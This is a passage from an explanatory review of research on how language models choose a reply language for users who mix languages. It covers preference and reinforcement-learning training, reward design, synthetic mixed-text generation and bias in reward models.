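Telling a model the user's languages helps it choose better. With Jang and colleagues' rule in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra passed 63.2% of PULSE cases when it had to infer the user's languages and 78.2% when the prompt also stated them. Wrong guesses about the user's languages therefore explain less than half of the failures.

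Even 78.2% is below the 83.3% that a model would score by always using the user's first language, which the prompt stated. Models almost always follow an instruction that names a language, so a developer who knows a user's first language could probably get a higher score by replacing the rule with "Reply in Korean", for example.

### Training on pairs of replies

*Lost in the Mix* compared prompting with training on a related problem, understanding mixed questions. *Lost in the Mix* found that prompts had inconsistent effects, while training on mixed text brought modest but reliable gains. To improve the choice of reply language, Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, one marked as better. They built the pairs as follows:

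1. They turned requests from LIMA, an existing training set, into mixed Korean-English requests with a clear matrix language.
2. They had OLMo 3.1 write several replies to each one, without telling it which language to use.
3. They paired a reply in the matrix language (the "chosen" one) with a reply in the wrong language (the "rejected" one).
4. If no reply was in the right language, they told the model which language to use and took the result as the chosen reply. The training example left out that instruction.

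This produced 1,079 pairs. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × [log *P*(chosen) − log *P*(rejected)]),

where *P* is the probability the model assigns to a reply, β is a constant (here 0.1) and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the difference in brackets is −20, so the model strongly favours the wrong-language reply. The quantity is then 2.13. If training moves the difference to +10, it falls to 0.31. Standard DPO also compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self, which the researchers omitted to save memory.

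They made one pass through the pairs in batches of 64, so they updated the model at most 17 times. The table shows the percentage of replies in the expected language before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English frame, Korean words | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean frame, English words | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
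| English frame, Chinese words | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese frame, English words | 97.4% | 95.9% |

These figures come from the preprint's table. The preprint's text instead gives 54.3% and 62.1% for the first row and 48.0% for the final Chinese-word score, but the gains are similar in size.

The improvement with Chinese words is the most encouraging result, because the training pairs contained no Chinese. The model seems to have learned something about English frames in general. But training removed only about a fifth of the errors on the first test, and a third of the English-framed questions still got a reply in the wrong language. Qwen 2.5 did better without any extra training.

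Training on the pairs also did little to improve the model's handling of mismatches, which the pairs didn't include. Its combined score on the two mismatch tests, weighted by the number of requests, rose from about 63% to 64%. To train a model to distinguish summarizing from editing, a developer would presumably need pairs that show the difference.

### Training a model to consider the user

In those pairs, the right language depended only on the question. Jang and colleagues wanted it to depend on the user as well, so they trained EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Qwen-3.5-9B in two stages.

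The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers paired each of 42 invented conversations with each of 659 questions to get 27,678 examples. For each, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a one-sentence answer in the matrix language that their rule required, keeping at least two words or phrases from the question in the other language.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight replies to the same question, and PULSE's detector identifies the form of each one, which determines its reward. In the table, "right" means the matrix language that the rule requires.

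| User's L2 | Right language, mixed | Right language only | Wrong language, mixed | Wrong language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Working | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Native-level | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A reply that the detector can't classify gets 0. GRPO then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

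Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a Korean speaker with limited English asks the English-framed question about why people do warm-up sets before exercise. The right matrix language is Korean. Here are four possible replies, all of which say that warm-up sets help to prevent injury:

| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
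| Main 운동 전에 워밍업 세트를 하는 reason은 부상 예방이에요. | 1.0 | 1.36 |
| 본운동 전에 워밍업 세트를 하면 부상을 예방할 수 있어요. | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| They help prevent 부상. | 0.2 | −0.82 |
| They help prevent injury. | 0.1 | −1.09 |

With only these four replies in the group, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. Both Korean replies become more likely, but training favours the first much more strongly, even though it uses the English words "main" and "reason" where a Korean speaker would normally use Korean ones. The instructions for the model answers encourage such sentences by requiring English words from the question. In an English-framed question, those are mostly ordinary words like "reason", because the key terms are already in Korean.

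### Is the trained model better than a simple habit?

The table gives the percentage of PULSE cases passed with users whose conversations were not in the training data.

| Training | EXAONE | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Both | 85.4% | 86.6% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning alone achieved little, probably because it can only strengthen replies that a model already produces. If all eight replies to a Korean-framed question have a Korean frame, the model can't learn from them to answer in English.

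The fully trained models had pass rates of 98.4% and 99.0% with the 42 users from the training data. The questions were new, but each conversation had appeared in training hundreds of times, so the models could have learned which language goes with which conversation. The scores with new users are a better guide to how the models would do with real people.

Those scores are only 2.1 and 3.3 points above the 83.3% for always using the L1. The test has just 18 conversations, each counting for 5.6%, so misjudging one more user's L1 could erase either lead.

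EXAONE did learn more than the simple habit, though. Jang and colleagues report a breakdown for a version trained on half as many reinforcement-learning examples:

| Users | Trained EXAONE | Always using the L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited or working L2 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Native-level L2, question framed in L1 | About 99% | 100% |
| Native-level L2, question framed in L2 | 38.8% | 0% |

The last row is the only one in which the assistant has to depart from the user's first language, and the trained model usually failed to do so. When the researchers raised the share of native-level users in the training data from a third to two-thirds, the score in that row rose from 38.8% to 46.8%, while the score for limited and working users fell from 92.7% to 91.0%. The overall score stayed near 85%. A developer would have to decide which error matters more. Korean speakers with limited English lose more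 from an English answer than fluent bilinguals do from a Korean one, and the survey only weakly supported the rule for fluent users.

The training partly carried over to other language pairs. Without further training, EXAONE passed 75.5% of Chinese-English cases and Qwen 81.1%. On Korean-Chinese, EXAONE passed 73.8% and Qwen 72.9%, far above their scores before training. But always using the user's first language would again score 83.3% on both pairs, so for these users a saved first-language setting would be more reliable than the trained models.

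### What the reward leaves out

PULSE's reward is higher for a mixed reply than for one entirely in the right language, for every kind of user. The survey of bilinguals doesn't justify this. Participants could select up to two of the four replies to each question, and the published results combine the mixed and single-language replies that fit the rule. The results therefore provide some support for the choice of matrix language but none for adding words from the other language.

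In a second part of the survey, the same 25 people rated 24 replies from the trained models. The ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5, with 4.05 for "purposeful code-switching". Participants evidently found the mixing acceptable, but they had no single-language replies to compare it with. In the Hindi-English experiments, where people did compare the two, a sizeable minority disliked mixing.

The model didn't need the preference for mixing to choose the right matrix language either. When Jang and colleagues gave EXAONE a reward of 1 for either acceptable form and 0 for anything else, its pass rates changed by at most 0.7 points. The graded reward mainly produced more mixed replies. A developer could use the simpler reward, but would also need to add single-language answers to the first stage, where every example answer was mixed.

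The reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. A reply claiming that warm-up sets cause injuries would get the full 1.0 if it had a Korean frame and an English word. *LANG* (2026), which uses GRPO to train reasoning in several languages, gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all correct. This is practical for problems with checkable answers, but for a question about an awkward email, a person or another model would have to judge the content.

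Rewarding only correctness can be just as harmful. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers' company, Gnani.AI, had trained in English and eight Indian languages. They used GRPO to improve its mathematics, tool use and other skills, with no reward for the language of its answers. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 36 points. But when it answered questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

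Early in that training, answers in Latin letters received higher rewards than answers in Indian scripts, by an average of 0.168. Most of the difference came from tasks whose graders accepted answers such as numerals and the names of software functions. A preference for Latin script can therefore emerge without anyone intending it. The result also lends some support to Oh and colleagues' suggestion that training on checkable problems pushes models towards English.

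The company first overcorrected by training the model on Indian-language data with a reward for Indian-language output, and the model then answered English prompts in Indian scripts. The researchers next kept some English examples and rewarded each reply for matching its own target language. The new version did much better on the passage questions but lost 13 to 14 points on tests of general knowledge and coding. It also used the requested script in only 84.6% of replies to one set of instructions, down from 95.1% before any reinforcement learning. Several parts of the training changed at once, so the losses can't be attributed to the language reward alone.

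*TLPO* (2026) adjusts individual tokens instead of whole replies. It reports better language consistency with no loss of accuracy on other tasks. This method might help with the stray Cyrillic letters that some models put into Korean. For users who mix languages, though, the training would have to distinguish a stray word from one the user wants to keep, such as *imo* in an English explanation.

### Finding natural mixed text

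OLMo's preference training needed mixed-language questions but no mixed-language replies. Teaching a model to mix languages well requires good examples, but no large collections of mixed text are publicly available, according to *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024), a Hindi-English study. Researchers therefore often generate their own.

Poplack's equivalence constraint is one way to keep generated text grammatical. It holds that people switch languages only where the word order of both languages matches, so the switch breaks neither language's rules. In *Linguistics Theory Meets LLM*, Kuwanto, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) apply a simplified version to a sentence and its translation. They match each word with its counterpart and reject any pair whose order relative to another pair is reversed in the translation.

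Take "I want a red car" and its Spanish translation, *Quiero un coche rojo*:

| Pair | Position in English | Position in Spanish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| want / *quiero* | 2 | 1 | Pass |
| a / *un* | 3 | 2 | Pass |
| red / *rojo* | 4 | 4 | Fail |
| car / *coche* | 5 | 3 | Fail |

"Red" comes before "car", but *rojo* comes after *coche*. The test therefore rules out *un rojo* car but allows *Quiero* a red car, which keeps the English phrase whole.

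The word-order test is too strict for some ordinary sentences. *Mujhe kal ki meeting reschedule karni hai* ("I have to reschedule tomorrow's meeting") is natural, but "meeting" and "reschedule" would both fail because the verb comes before "meeting" in English and after it in Hindi. Poplack could count the two words as borrowings, and Myers-Scotton's model allows them as insertions in a Hindi frame. A program that applied only the word-order test would remove them.

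Kuwanto and colleagues gave language models a list of words that passed the test and asked for a mixed sentence containing them. Bilingual speakers of Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam rated the results from 1 to 3. With English source sentences, the list raised Llama 3.1's average fluency only from 1.40 to 1.42. With source sentences in the Indian languages, average fluency fell from 1.93 to 1.83 for Llama 3.1 and from 2.14 to 1.69 for the older Llama 3. The researchers suspect that the models had already seen many Indian-language sentences with English words in them. If so, the list may have interfered with something the models already did well.

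The choice of frame seems to matter more. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, GPT-5.2 rewrote English questions as mixed text in 12 language pairs, some of them in two scripts. Native speakers rated the naturalness of text with a non-English frame at 3.88 out of 5 on average, and text with an English frame at 2.99. But models answered the English-framed versions slightly better, so a developer who selected training text by how well models handled it would tend to choose the less natural kind. No method worked well for Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, whose mixtures with English never averaged above 2.71.

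### Whose judgement does the model learn?

Many developers train assistants with a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which replies human raters prefer and then scores the assistant's replies. If the raters think a dialect sounds careless, the reward model can teach an assistant to avoid it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models by translating requests and replies from standard American English into African American English (AAE). The models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the AAE versions. They also tended to favour replies in standard English, even when the request was in AAE.

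Part of this bias may be a reaction to bad translation. All 17 models scored the standard English replies higher than the machine-translated ones. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of human-written texts, nine models significantly preferred the AAE version and six preferred the standard one. These texts weren't replies to anything, so the result is weak evidence about conversation, but it suggests that unnatural test material can exaggerate a bias.

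Raters can also teach a model to caricature how a community speaks. Someone from outside the community may reward a reply as "authentic" because it is full of slang that people in the community would find excessive. Even insiders disagree. Most of the bilinguals who rated sentences for Kuwanto and colleagues came from big Indian cities and often mixed languages, but they differed widely in how much switching they favoured. A model trained on their ratings might learn an urban style that sounds affected in a small town.

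Pooling raters' choices hides such differences. If 100 raters were divided like the participants in the 2018 Hindi-English study, and the undecided third split evenly, mixed replies would win by 55 votes to 45. Training on the majority's choice would then push the model to mix languages with everyone. If six raters switched away from mixed replies, the same method would teach it to normalize instead.

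Kuwanto and colleagues propose training models on preferences together with the rater's age, region and command of each language, so that the model could learn how preferences differ between people. But an assistant would have to know or guess those details about its user, with the same risks as guessing a first language from a name. It would be safer to record how each rater writes and which style they say they want instead. An assistant can get both from its users without asking where they live or how old they are.
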